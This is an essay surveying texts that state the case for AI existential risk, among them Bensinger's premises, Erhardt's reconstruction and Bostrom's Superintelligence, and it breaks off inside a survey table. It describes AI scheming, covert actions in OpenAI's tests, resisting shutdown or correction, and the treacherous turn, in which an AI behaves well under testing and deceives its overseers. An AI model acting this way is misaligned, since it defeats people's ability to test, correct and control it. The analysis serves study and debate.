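# Which texts state the case that AI is an existential risk, and which should critics answer?

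## What is the case for AI existential risk, and what would make one text authoritative?

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that advanced AI could kill every human being or permanently take away humanity's control over its own future. An *existential risk* is a risk of either outcome. The arguments that advanced AI poses a substantial risk of this kind (together, the *risk case*) have developed over more than two decades in books, academic papers, long reports, forum posts and company documents. None of these is a *canonical statement*, a single text that proponents and critics both accept as the standard version, so anyone who wants to test the risk case first has to choose a text.

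The most common version of the argument has four steps: AI systems come to exceed human ability; their goals differ from the ones their developers intended; most goals give a capable system a reason to gain power; and people notice the problem too late to correct it.

### The argument, step by step

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The best-known route to it is an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI ability that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued in the 1960s that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that beat people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

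The philosopher David Chalmers later turned this into premises. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, sets out and examines them. Chalmers argues from human-level AI to AI that surpasses most humans, and from there to AI far beyond the human level. The last step needs a "proportionality thesis" that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If I(t) is the intelligence available at time t and C(t) is the design capacity, then C(t) = a × I(t) for some positive constant a. A system that is 10% more intelligent is then 10% better at designing its successor, and the gains can compound.

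Bales and colleagues see two weaknesses here. First, the equation makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity we can multiply, like weight. If we can only rank minds, "10% more" has no meaning. Second, even if the equation makes sense, each increase in intelligence may add less design ability than the one before. They think neither side has made a fully convincing case.

The risk case can be made without an intelligence explosion, though. Software is easy to copy, so a large number of merely capable systems could together hold a great deal of power, and people might hand over control voluntarily, as an army might with its drones. This matters to anyone choosing a text to criticize, because the explosion is optional in some versions of the case and a *required premise* in others, meaning that the conclusion does not follow without it.

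The next part of the case is *misalignment*, which means an AI system having goals that its developers did not intend. Developers often train AI systems by letting them attempt a task, scoring the result and adjusting the system toward higher scores. The score can reward the wrong behavior, just as paying call-center staff for every call they close leads to short calls and unsolved complaints. One system that was scored on points in a boat-racing game steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Even a well-chosen score can produce unintended goals. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It picked up shields for protection, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters.

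The case for existential risk requires severe misalignment, according to Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, one of the more careful recent critiques. Some writers use "misalignment" to mean having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, while others use it to mean unintended behavior that stems from a system's objectives. Under the goal-based definition, an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The risk case needs a system that would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals, and Thorstad finds no existing example of a wrongly learned goal that comes close to that.

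Proponents use the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, to answer the objection that a really intelligent system would know better than to pursue a bad goal. The thesis got its usual wording from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve good or bad goals. A superintelligence could in principle devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

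But this thesis is only a claim about what is possible, and we can't infer from it which goals real systems will end up with. Bostrom concedes in a footnote to his paper that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that human intentions and training materials will constrain the goals of actual systems, so facts about all possible goals may be irrelevant. Bales and colleagues largely agree that proponents should say more about the goals AI systems are likely to have.

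*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as survival and resources. Bostrom's everyday example is filing a tax return. Hardly anybody wants to file one for its own sake, but people with all sorts of aims do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with those aims. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would likewise have a use for money, because it could buy computing power.

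Thorstad thinks that this treats several claims as one. Power might help an agent reach its goals without the agent pursuing it, and an agent might pursue some power without going so far as to disempower humanity permanently. The risk case requires an agent that does go that far. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law. A proponent can reply that a misaligned system might lack that concern for other people. That seems right, but the argument then depends on whether AI systems would be misaligned, and how severely.

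An AI system may also resist being corrected or switched off. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to stop people from changing them. Bostrom considers this reason in a sense more fundamental than survival. Burden et al. summarize a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about a system with a shutdown button. If the system places too little value on shutdown, it will resist. If it places too much, it will try to make its overseers press the button. If its designers balance the values so that it is indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

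Correction is harder still if the system hides its goals. *Scheming* means an AI behaving well in training or testing to gain power later. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming AI to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and hides it so well that they look like an honest, unusually successful colleague.

Researchers often use the word more loosely than that definition. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) requires only that misalignment be covert, with no mention of power. OpenAI and its partner Apollo Research measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 13% of tests, and in 0.4% after training designed to prevent them. OpenAI warned that this training may just teach a model to hide its misalignment better, and that models sometimes notice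 they are being tested. Covert actions also need not be part of a plan to gain power, so these figures bear only indirectly on the case for existential risk.

The possibility of scheming also limits what critics can learn by asking a model about its intentions. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such a model doesn't take clumsy instructions literally, as the machines in older thought experiments do, but much weaker evidence about its goals, because a scheming system would have given the same answer.

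Developers might go ahead even if they suspected a problem. Bales and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between governments rewards speed over caution, and that some people would not take the warnings seriously.

Not all proponents of the risk case hold it as a deduction, although it looks like one when laid out this way. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), describes the real grounds as a judgment of probability based on many lines of evidence, and says that different people find different lines most important. A critic who refutes one premise may therefore barely change some proponents' minds.

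### Where people have written it down

Burden et al. regard most thinking on the subject before 2000 as speculation, though some of it was influential. The novelist Vernor Vinge, drawing on Good, raised the possibility of human extinction in a 1993 essay. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to build safe advanced AI. It began to concentrate on the dangers only later.

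The institute put its early work on the web and treated it a bit like software. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe how to design an AI that would reliably benefit people. Version 1.0 followed several 0.9 drafts and ran to about 280 pages, including a glossary, a version history and answers to questions raised on mailing lists. The institute published it without a journal or a press and invited comments.

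The argument next moved to blogs, where in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of posts that later became a book. Late in the debate, Hanson titled a post "What Core Argument?" Part of the appeal of blogging was speed. Yudkowsky reports that he writes blog posts much faster than formal work, which he writes extremely slowly.

In academic publishing, by contrast, referees review a text before it appears, and it doesn't change afterwards, so it is easy to cite but hard to update. Bostrom's 2012 paper appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*, and Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Burden et al. say a new era of the field began shortly after the book came out, with much more experimental work on real systems.

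Reports have room to spell out every premise, and their authors can reissue them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI dates from 2021, and a version of its argument appeared in 2025; Thorstad quotes the later wording and notes that the earlier one is slightly fuller. Forum posts can be any length, are reviewed in public by whoever comments, and may change after people have started quoting them. Company documents describe the company's own products and go out of date quickly. OpenAI's scheming tests predated GPT-5, so the results were already one model behind on the day OpenAI announced them. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a trade book, for which an author answers to an editor and general readers instead of referees.

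Given these habits, critics should give more weight to a missing step in a long report that claims to list all its premises than to one in a forum post. The forum author may have assumed that regular readers already knew the step.

### Four senses of authority

People who call a text authoritative may mean any of four things. The text may give its author's settled view. Other proponents may endorse it, meaning they would accept its argument as their own. It may be influential, in that many people read and cite it. Or it may be strong, in that it gives the best existing version of the argument and so is the hardest to refute.

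*Creating Friendly AI* shows that a text can be endorsed without giving its author's settled view. It opens with praise from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI in many years, and from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, though blurbs are a weak kind of endorsement. But Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier, which includes this text, as the work of a different person of the same name, whose opinions he does not share. A critic who refuted it today would be refuting views that Yudkowsky has already given up.

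Influence is the easiest of the four to observe and probably the easiest to misread. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) gave the field the idea of an intelligence explosion, but it begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Few people who now cite the essay as a warning would put it like that. Hostile readers can also make a text famous. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post, describes a machine-learning researcher who knew one of Yudkowsky's early essays and considered it the work of a crank. And people can respect someone's role in developing an argument without accepting that person's conclusions. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that Yudkowsky developed many of the initial arguments but recommends giving his estimates no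 more weight than those of other established researchers.

An argument's strength and its endorsement by proponents diverge most often when a critic writes a *reconstruction*, a restatement of someone's argument as explicit premises and a conclusion. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) reduced what they called the standard argument to two premises: that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argued that "intelligence" had to mean something different in each premise, which would make the argument invalid. They asked for comments in a forum post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). One reader took the first premise to mean that a superintelligent AI would *definitely* escape human control, and doubted that most proponents believed that. This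 objection is about endorsement, so a more logically careful reconstruction would not answer it, whether or not Müller and Cannon are right about validity.

Listing an argument's premises explicitly makes it easier to check, but the argument may still turn out to be weak. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a wiki page, lays out its premises one by one and then concedes that it is unclear how likely they are.

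A text can also lose authority with time, because its author changes position or because the technology changes. In May 2004, Yudkowsky jokingly predicted that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his proposal about which values to give a powerful AI, would hold up until late June. He then added an update saying that it had lasted two days, though it was still not far from the mark. An argument about machines whose programmers must write in every goal by hand loses strength once developers train systems on vast amounts of human writing, even if its author still believes it. Such texts may remain almost as influential as before, because readers can go on citing them for years.

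## What happened when people asked for a canonical statement?

In the spring of 2023 David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for the "AGI ruin" argument, which holds that artificial general intelligence will destroy humanity. Ideally he wanted it "laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". He was not a hostile reader, and had himself put Good's argument into premises in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010).

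*Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (Erhardt, 2023) describes Yudkowsky answering by pointing to lists of relevant considerations, while Chalmers kept asking how they fitted together. Chalmers saw many considerations "but no clear central chain of reasoning", and eventually suggested a formulation himself. Erhardt thought they had partly talked past each other, because Chalmers wanted the numbered premises that analytic philosophers prefer and Yudkowsky never supplied them.

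Yudkowsky had resisted this kind of summary before. He asked readers of his long written dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo not to summarize it by naming his main idea or key point.

### Bensinger's five premises

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied to Chalmers on 7 May with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. The structure was artificial because it turned a judgment of probability into something like a deduction. His argument concerns "STEM-level AGI", which is AI with the basic mental machinery for human-level reasoning about all the hard sciences. It also refers to *alignment*, the work of preventing misalignment. The first three premises describe what happens by default, if nobody makes a breakthrough in alignment:

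1. STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation, and don't value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill all humans if they can.
2. STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Unless there is a breakthrough in global coordination, developers will scale up early STEM-level AGIs until they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or coordination are very unlikely to come before STEM-level AGI, then premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill all humans.
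5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

Bensinger concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone. By "early" he means within five years of its invention, and he thought a few months was plausible.

Bensinger saw that ordinary instrumental convergence would not be enough for premise 1, because the argument needs a wide range of goals to favor killing everyone when the opportunity arises. Thorstad later pointed to much the same gap. Bensinger answers that humans are a potential threat to an AI and use resources it could put to other ends, so most goals that leave out human welfare would favor killing us if the AI could do it easily and reliably. This argument applies to careless developers. Careful developers might try to use their own AGI to stop anyone else's from destroying the world, which Bensinger calls a "pivotal act". He argues that they would probably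 fail too, because nobody knows how to make a system that capable without making it dangerous.

Chalmers then asked for canonical defenses of the premises, especially 1, 2 and 5. Bensinger collected dozens of links, but he knew of no good source that fully captured MIRI's view of why such systems would pursue goals at all. MIRI had also never written a canonical argument that the systems would be very powerful, and he didn't think it had a central argument for premise 5. He explained that MIRI was more interested in making premise 5 false than in describing it, and that the situation would keep changing if things went well. Erhardt's diagnosis is therefore incomplete, because some of the supporting arguments didn't exist in one place even after someone had put the main argument into the format Chalmers wanted.

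Bensinger had also adapted the argument to its audience. In an earlier post on why he expected ruin, he did not discuss the "goals" of AI systems but argued that any series of actions that pushes the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state tends to be dangerous. He added goals because he expected Chalmers's readers to be quite different from his own. He focused on human survival for a similar reason, although he thought it more important that AGI would probably create nothing of value in our place. The later post is therefore not quite his preferred version of the case. He published it without waiting for his colleagues to endorse it, and he did not claim that other proponents would accept it.

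### Erhardt's sixteen lines

Five days later Erhardt posted a version with sixteen numbered lines forming four linked arguments. It relies on the idea of a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it.

The opening argument (lines 1 to 3) is that a powerful AI will move the world a long way toward whatever its utility function favors. If we fail at alignment, that function will be hostile to human values, and the AI will move the world in a hostile direction. Lines 4 to 9 argue that we should expect to fail. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable way of picking one will probably pick a hostile one. Developers will use gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a system toward higher scores, which is unreliable, so the AI will probably end up hostile.

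The remaining lines support two of those steps. Erhardt argues that most utility functions are hostile because satisfying any of them takes resources, which are limited, so maximizing one gets in the way of the others. Erhardt also argues that gradient descent is unreliable because it resembles natural selection, which favored ancestors who spread their genes but gave us various goals that substitute for spreading them.

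Erhardt warned that not all of these arguments were deductively valid and invited improvements. Nobody left a comment on the post.

### What the two versions leave undefended

Both writers hold that AI systems will probably not have goals that are good for us. Bensinger supports this mostly with links to earlier writing on how complex human values are and how hard it would be to give a machine even the part of them that safety requires. Erhardt offers an actual argument, which is easier to check but also easier to refute. An unreliable process doesn't necessarily choose at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet a bad typist's emails are usually readable. Erhardt's argument works only if training misses by a wide margin, and his only support for that is a comparison with natural selection, which he marked with a question mark himself.

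He also asked, beside line 2, whether failed alignment produces a hostile AI by definition. It doesn't under the looser definitions of misalignment. Thorstad's AI that slightly overvalues green tea would be misaligned, but not hostile to humanity.

Bensinger's premise about conflict between humans and AI makes a much stronger claim than Erhardt's. Erhardt's lines about resources establish only that different goals compete. Two families bidding for the same house also have competing goals, but we wouldn't normally call them hostile. To get from competition to catastrophe, Erhardt has to assume that the AI would keep maximizing without limit and be strong enough to win. Bensinger says that such systems would want to kill us, though one of his readers thought this overstated. The reader pointed out that an AI indifferent to us would still depend on human industry to keep it running, and would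 want to kill us only if it was confident it could replace all that work.

Erhardt puts the word "powerful" in line 1, whereas Bensinger gives the AI's capabilities their own premise. To support it, he quotes an argument that thinking is the main bottleneck to gaining power. For example, an AI with an internet connection could obtain money anonymously and pay people it had never met to do laboratory work. Some readers replied that new technology also depends on experiments, which extra intelligence can't fully replace. Another answered that humans had taken over many environments in millennia, much faster than they could have adapted by evolution. This disagreement matters a good deal for the five-year deadline, and neither formulation settles it.

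Bensinger found premise 4, which joins the others, fairly obvious. But he conceded that three strong defaults might not add up to "very likely". If each of premises 1 to 3 had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Bensinger said he could define "strong default" as strong enough to make premise 4 true. That would make the first three premises harder to establish.

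The largest difference is over what people will do in the meantime. Erhardt has no premise about this, so his argument would be the same whether developers tested their systems for decades or not at all. Bensinger addresses it in premise 5, but he admits that the premise is stronger than he needs. A breakthrough might come and still be too small to prevent disaster. A critic who found a single breakthrough would therefore refute the premise as worded but leave the worry behind it largely intact.

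### Cowen asks for a model

*Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) recounts that in April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote a blog post, with a title ending in "Model this!", in response to a paper claiming that natural selection favors AIs over humans. He said he didn't understand why the paper's author found it so forceful. The next month, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) announced an episode of EconTalk, an economics podcast, in which he argued that people who fear AI will destroy mankind must make a more convincing case.

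Cowen said that for COVID and climate change, anyone can examine the assumptions of mathematical models and compare the models with data. He had asked well-informed people for a comparable model of how AI would end the world, and concluded that nobody had made one in about twenty years of serious discussion. He complained that proponents instead wrote very long online pieces that piled up arguments and made people anxious.

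Some forum readers replied that models did exist and named several that forecast when AI would match human abilities or how fast it would transform the economy. Others pointed out that those models stop before the AI kills anyone. The blogger Rohit Krishnan had already tried to model the whole path to that outcome with a version of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying a series of factors. Another person built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once AIs become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. According to that person, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

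Other readers questioned the demand itself. One argued that nobody ten million years ago could have built a model and tested it against data to show that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. Another pointed out that we have good models of nuclear fission but no good model of whether a particular government will decide to build a bomb, and that we consult experts about such decisions instead.

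Cowen was right that a model forces its author to state assumptions. Chalmers's equation for the intelligence explosion did this, which helped readers see at once which assumption to attack. But a model of an event that has never happened can't be tested the way a COVID model can. Its answer would depend on guesses about the things people disagree about, and the equations might make those guesses seem more certain than they are.

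### Barnett asks for an article

In December 2023, Matthew Barnett asked the Effective Altruism Forum for the best article, or set of articles, making a comprehensive case that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) His post, *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (Barnett, 2023), accepted parts of the risk case. He expected AIs to become vastly more powerful than humans and thought they might well have substantially different values. But he listed twelve points on which he suspected he disagreed with most effective altruists, and he didn't know which of them they considered important. He wanted to write a rebuttal to a text he could quote, as Quintin Pope had done for a podcast appearance by Yudkowsky in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer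 Yudkowsky”*.

Barnett had considered Carlsmith's report, but Carlsmith had originally put the risk at only 5% by 2070, which made him an odd representative of people with higher estimates.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, answered that no comprehensive article was both up to date and reasonable. He suggested three narrower pieces, and Barnett found a gap in each:

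- *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* has a conclusion that depends, as its title indicates, on nobody taking specific countermeasures. Barnett thought it extremely likely that people would take some.
- *Scheming AIs*, by Carlsmith, seemed to Barnett on a quick look to be about whether AIs will sometimes lie to get power. He wanted an argument that they would do it often and severely enough to cause a catastrophe.
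- *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* contained nothing that Barnett critically disagreed with, and it wasn't directly about existential risk.

Greenblatt thought Barnett had slightly undersold *Scheming AIs* but otherwise accepted these descriptions. He then sketched the missing argument in two steps. First, powerful AIs are reasonably likely to scheme, and developers won't be able to remove the scheming without catching an AI in the act. Second, the schemers will be able to take over before the technology to remove scheming arrives, and they will succeed. He said neither step was trivial. The second depends on how far safety research advances, whether developers can get useful safety work out of AIs they don't trust, what happens after they catch one scheming, and how much time they have before much stronger systems appear.

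In response to the point about countermeasures, Karthik Tadepalli asked what would follow if people took good countermeasures *because* effective altruists had warned them. The warnings would then look wrong because they had worked. Barnett replied that people would very likely have acted anyway. Either way, an argument about what happens without countermeasures needs an estimate of how likely they are and how well they would work before it can get Barnett to a 10% risk.

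Other people suggested other texts, usually with an apology:

- One commenter considered Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series the closest thing to an effective altruist perspective in a single document.
- Another recommended an overview of AI risks by Dan Hendrycks, which was comprehensive but didn't go much into probabilities or extinction.
- Wei Dai offered a list of the risks that different people had raised, as a reference from which Barnett could pick some to answer.
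- Oliver Habryka often linked to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities. He found it pretty comprehensive, but said it wasn't a canonical answer or a strict argument.

A commenter called titotal wanted a realistic outline of *how* AI would cause extinction, which most of these lacked. Barnett sympathized. He imagined that we brought back Neanderthals, made them smarter and stronger than us, and let them join our society. They might eventually be able to kill us all, he wrote, but we would still want a specific, plausible account of why they would.

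Two replies questioned whether such an article could exist. One commenter expected the search to disappoint because people disagreed too much about the dangers for there to be a single effective altruist view. Another used a scheme from Ngo that sorts the field into five clusters. The MIRI cluster, which includes Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks catastrophe is very likely because of instrumental convergence and deception by AIs. A "structural risk" cluster, which includes Hendrycks, thinks catastrophe is more likely than not for different reasons, such as the interactions among many AI systems and institutions. A third cluster, around Paul Christiano and Karnofsky, worries about power-seeking AI but is more optimistic than the other two.

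A few days later Barnett said that if he wrote the critique at all, he would probably aim it at *Without specific countermeasures* and *Scheming AIs*. They came closest to a detailed case that researchers still felt comfortable endorsing, and he believed that the safety team at Google DeepMind more or less endorsed the first. He disagreed more strongly with Yudkowsky's list but passed over it because MIRI's views had already attracted so much criticism. Nearly two years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there was still "no standard argument to respond to".

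### Why did nobody have the text?

Bensinger's explanation is that the evidence is cumulative. That probably rules out a short proof, but it doesn't rule out a long document. The case that smoking causes lung cancer is also cumulative, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report that set out the various lines of evidence together. Proponents could have written a similar report about AI, stating how much weight they gave each line of evidence.

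Disagreement among proponents explains more. Bensinger concluded that AGI would very likely kill everyone. In Barnett's thread, Greenblatt put the chance of a violent or illegal AI takeover at perhaps 25%, and thought extinction was unlikely even if that happened. The two could not endorse the same conclusion, let alone the same premises. Commenters in the thread also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe. One thought it would be a catastrophe for humans to live as the pampered pets of a friendly superintelligence, while another was fine with that as long as the AI was benevolent and conscious.

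Still, disagreement between groups can't explain why MIRI, a small organization with fairly unified views, lacked central arguments for some of Bensinger's premises. Weak incentives seem to be the best explanation. MIRI's staff preferred working on the problem to describing it, and Greenblatt described a comprehensive case as an open project that somebody might complete in the next few years. Some proponents also have a reason to leave out the detailed scenarios that skeptics ask for, because they worry that describing these scenarios could help bring them about.

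A canonical statement may also be hard to write. Michael Nielsen set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought, but needed several months. After struggling with an ordinary essay, he wrote up his conclusions in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) as an imaginary interview distilled from many real conversations.

The interview form suits the subject because readers get stuck in different places. Bensinger's readers objected that "STEM-level" was ambiguous, that an AI's preferences might not amount to a single coherent goal, and that intelligence alone can't produce new technology. An author who answered all of these at length would lose the readers who had only one of the doubts. A single document would not have satisfied Chalmers, Cowen and Barnett either. Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* cites Robin Hanson on a related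 problem. Small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own language, and outsiders don't bother to learn it, so their objections stay general. A good standard text would help, but somebody inside the group has to want to write for outsiders.

### Does the gap count against the risk case?

One skeptical forum commenter said there were cogent overviews of AI safety that did not predict near-certain doom, and articles that predicted it without rigor, but none that made a rigorous case for it. The commenter concluded that there were no good reasons to believe doom was nearly certain. This argument has some force, because people who think everyone is about to die have an unusually strong motive to persuade others, and they had been writing about it for two decades.

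The opposite answer is that the danger of a technology doesn't depend on the quality of the literature about it. A true claim could lack a standard text because of disagreement, weak incentives or a scattered readership. The skeptics were no better organized. Barnett called his own disagreements "all over the place" and hadn't written them up either.

I expect a sound case to be somewhat more likely than an unsound one to get a good write-up, so the lack of a standard text is evidence against the case, though probably weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound case would lack a standard text 60% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time. Someone who began 50% confident that the case is sound would then drop to 40%.

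The missing arguments weaken confident versions of the case more than cautious ones. Bensinger needs every premise to be very likely, and he could point to no central defense of some of them. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can be much less sure of each premise, because five premises with a 63% chance each, given the ones before, have about a 10% chance of all being true.

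## Does Bostrom's Superintelligence still state the case?

Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made the risk case at book length in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), well before Chalmers and Barnett asked for a text in 2023. The book starts with how people might build a superintelligence and ends with what they should do before anyone succeeds.

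Bostrom doesn't number the premises of his main argument, so his readers have had to do it. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped which claims in Bostrom's book support which others. In Betz's wording, the conclusion is that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. This is milder than many people remember, because a default outcome is what happens if nobody prevents it, and Bostrom spends much of the book on how to prevent it.

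### The argument of the book

Bostrom begins with routes to superintelligence. Besides AI, he considers copying a human brain in software, improving human brains through genetics or drugs, and linking people and machines into better networks. The argument needs only one of these routes to work, so a critic gains little by showing that brain copying is impractical.

He then asks how fast the change would be. A *takeoff* is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom models it with a simple equation:

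rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise as AI nears the human level, because investors will notice, and to rise again after the "crossover", when the system does most of the work of improving itself. Recalcitrance might fall at the same time, for example if the system quickly reads the whole internet or its owners buy far more hardware. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't rule out a slow one.

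The equation is true more or less by definition, so its conclusions depend on the forecasts that go into it. The crossover may also be further away than it sounds. If a search company makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, which barely speeds up the next improvement. The feedback becomes strong only when the product does a large share of the company's work.

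Speed matters to Bostrom because a project that moves fast enough could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. In an online discussion of this chapter led by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, one reader compared this advantage to that of the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others objected that disease and local rebels had helped the Spaniards, and the reply was that an AI could find human allies too. Paul Christiano pointed out that a billion-dollar project could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest part of the world's output. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without a rapid and surprising jump in ability.

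Bostrom's route to a single dominant system depends heavily on a quick takeoff, but his broader conclusion may not. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who became one of the book's best-known critics, thought that a world with many badly misaligned systems would still face an existential risk. He wouldn't count on the systems to balance each other out, just as endangered gorillas shouldn't count on wars between human communities to protect them.

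Bostrom next uses the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence to explain why a superintelligence might have bad goals and a motive to acquire resources. He adds that people are made of useful atoms and depend on many more resources nearby. The conclusion requires the claim about resources, since an uncontrollable machine with no motive to acquire them might do us no harm. It also requires bad goals to be reasonably likely, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for proceeding as if the orthogonality thesis had shown this.

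Bostrom argues that developers could test an AI before release and still miss the danger, because it might cooperate while it is weak and strike without warning once it is strong. He calls this the *treacherous turn*. An excerpt from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes how this might look from outside. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Better AI then reduces the accidents, and people conclude that smarter systems are safer. Bostrom warns that this holds only up to a point, since "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." In his scenario, a team tests a promising general AI in a closed environment, gets excellent results and lets it out.

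The AI in such a story needn't care about its own survival. If it expected its programmers to replace it with a similar system that had the same goals, it might malfunction in some reassuring way so that they would trust the replacement too much. It also doesn't have to plan the turn from the beginning. An AI whose goal was to make its sponsor happy might give helpful answers and earn money for years, until it worked out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably.

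The treacherous turn isn't a premise of the basic argument, and Betz leaves it out of the map. A critic who refuted it would show that testing might save us, but not that an untested system would be safe. Still, without the treacherous turn, the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome is much weaker, because developers normally test their systems.

An awkward consequence of this argument is that good behavior can never rule out danger, since safe and dangerous systems both behave well. Even systems we already use could be waiting for a chance to do harm. Good behavior can still be evidence of safety as long as a dangerous system would sometimes slip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe system passes every test and a dangerous one passes each test 90% of the time. The dangerous one would then have about a 12% chance of passing 20 independent tests in a row (0.9^20). Bostrom worries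 that a clever enough system would pass nearly 100% of the time, in which case we would learn almost nothing from further tests.

Developers would also try to give their AI good goals. Bostrom replies that a goal can sound harmless even when the best way to achieve it is terrible. An AI told to make its sponsor happy, for example, might implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. He divides methods of control into those that limit what an AI can do and those that shape what it wants. He doesn't trust limits to hold against a system that can find ways around them that we missed, so he thinks we must learn to shape its values.

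### How it became the default target

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* benefited from its timing. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014) reported that the media were "buzzing" with concern because of comments by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking and Bostrom's new book. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) credits researchers at Bostrom's institute with bringing the idea of superintelligent AI to bestseller lists, academic study and the headquarters of the United Nations.

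The book also put the argument in one place. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) finds the whole argument already present, less explicitly, in a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky. He describes *Superintelligence* as a book-length elaboration of it and arguably the most important book so far on existential risk from AI. The book was also more practical for critics to work with than years of blog posts, because it came from a university press, had one author and gave page numbers to cite.

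That didn't guarantee that critics would engage with what was on those pages.

### Etzioni's survey

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers, and he presented his own survey.

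AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. In March 2016 the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. It had a single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows answered, a response rate of 41%:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
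| Within a decade | 0% |
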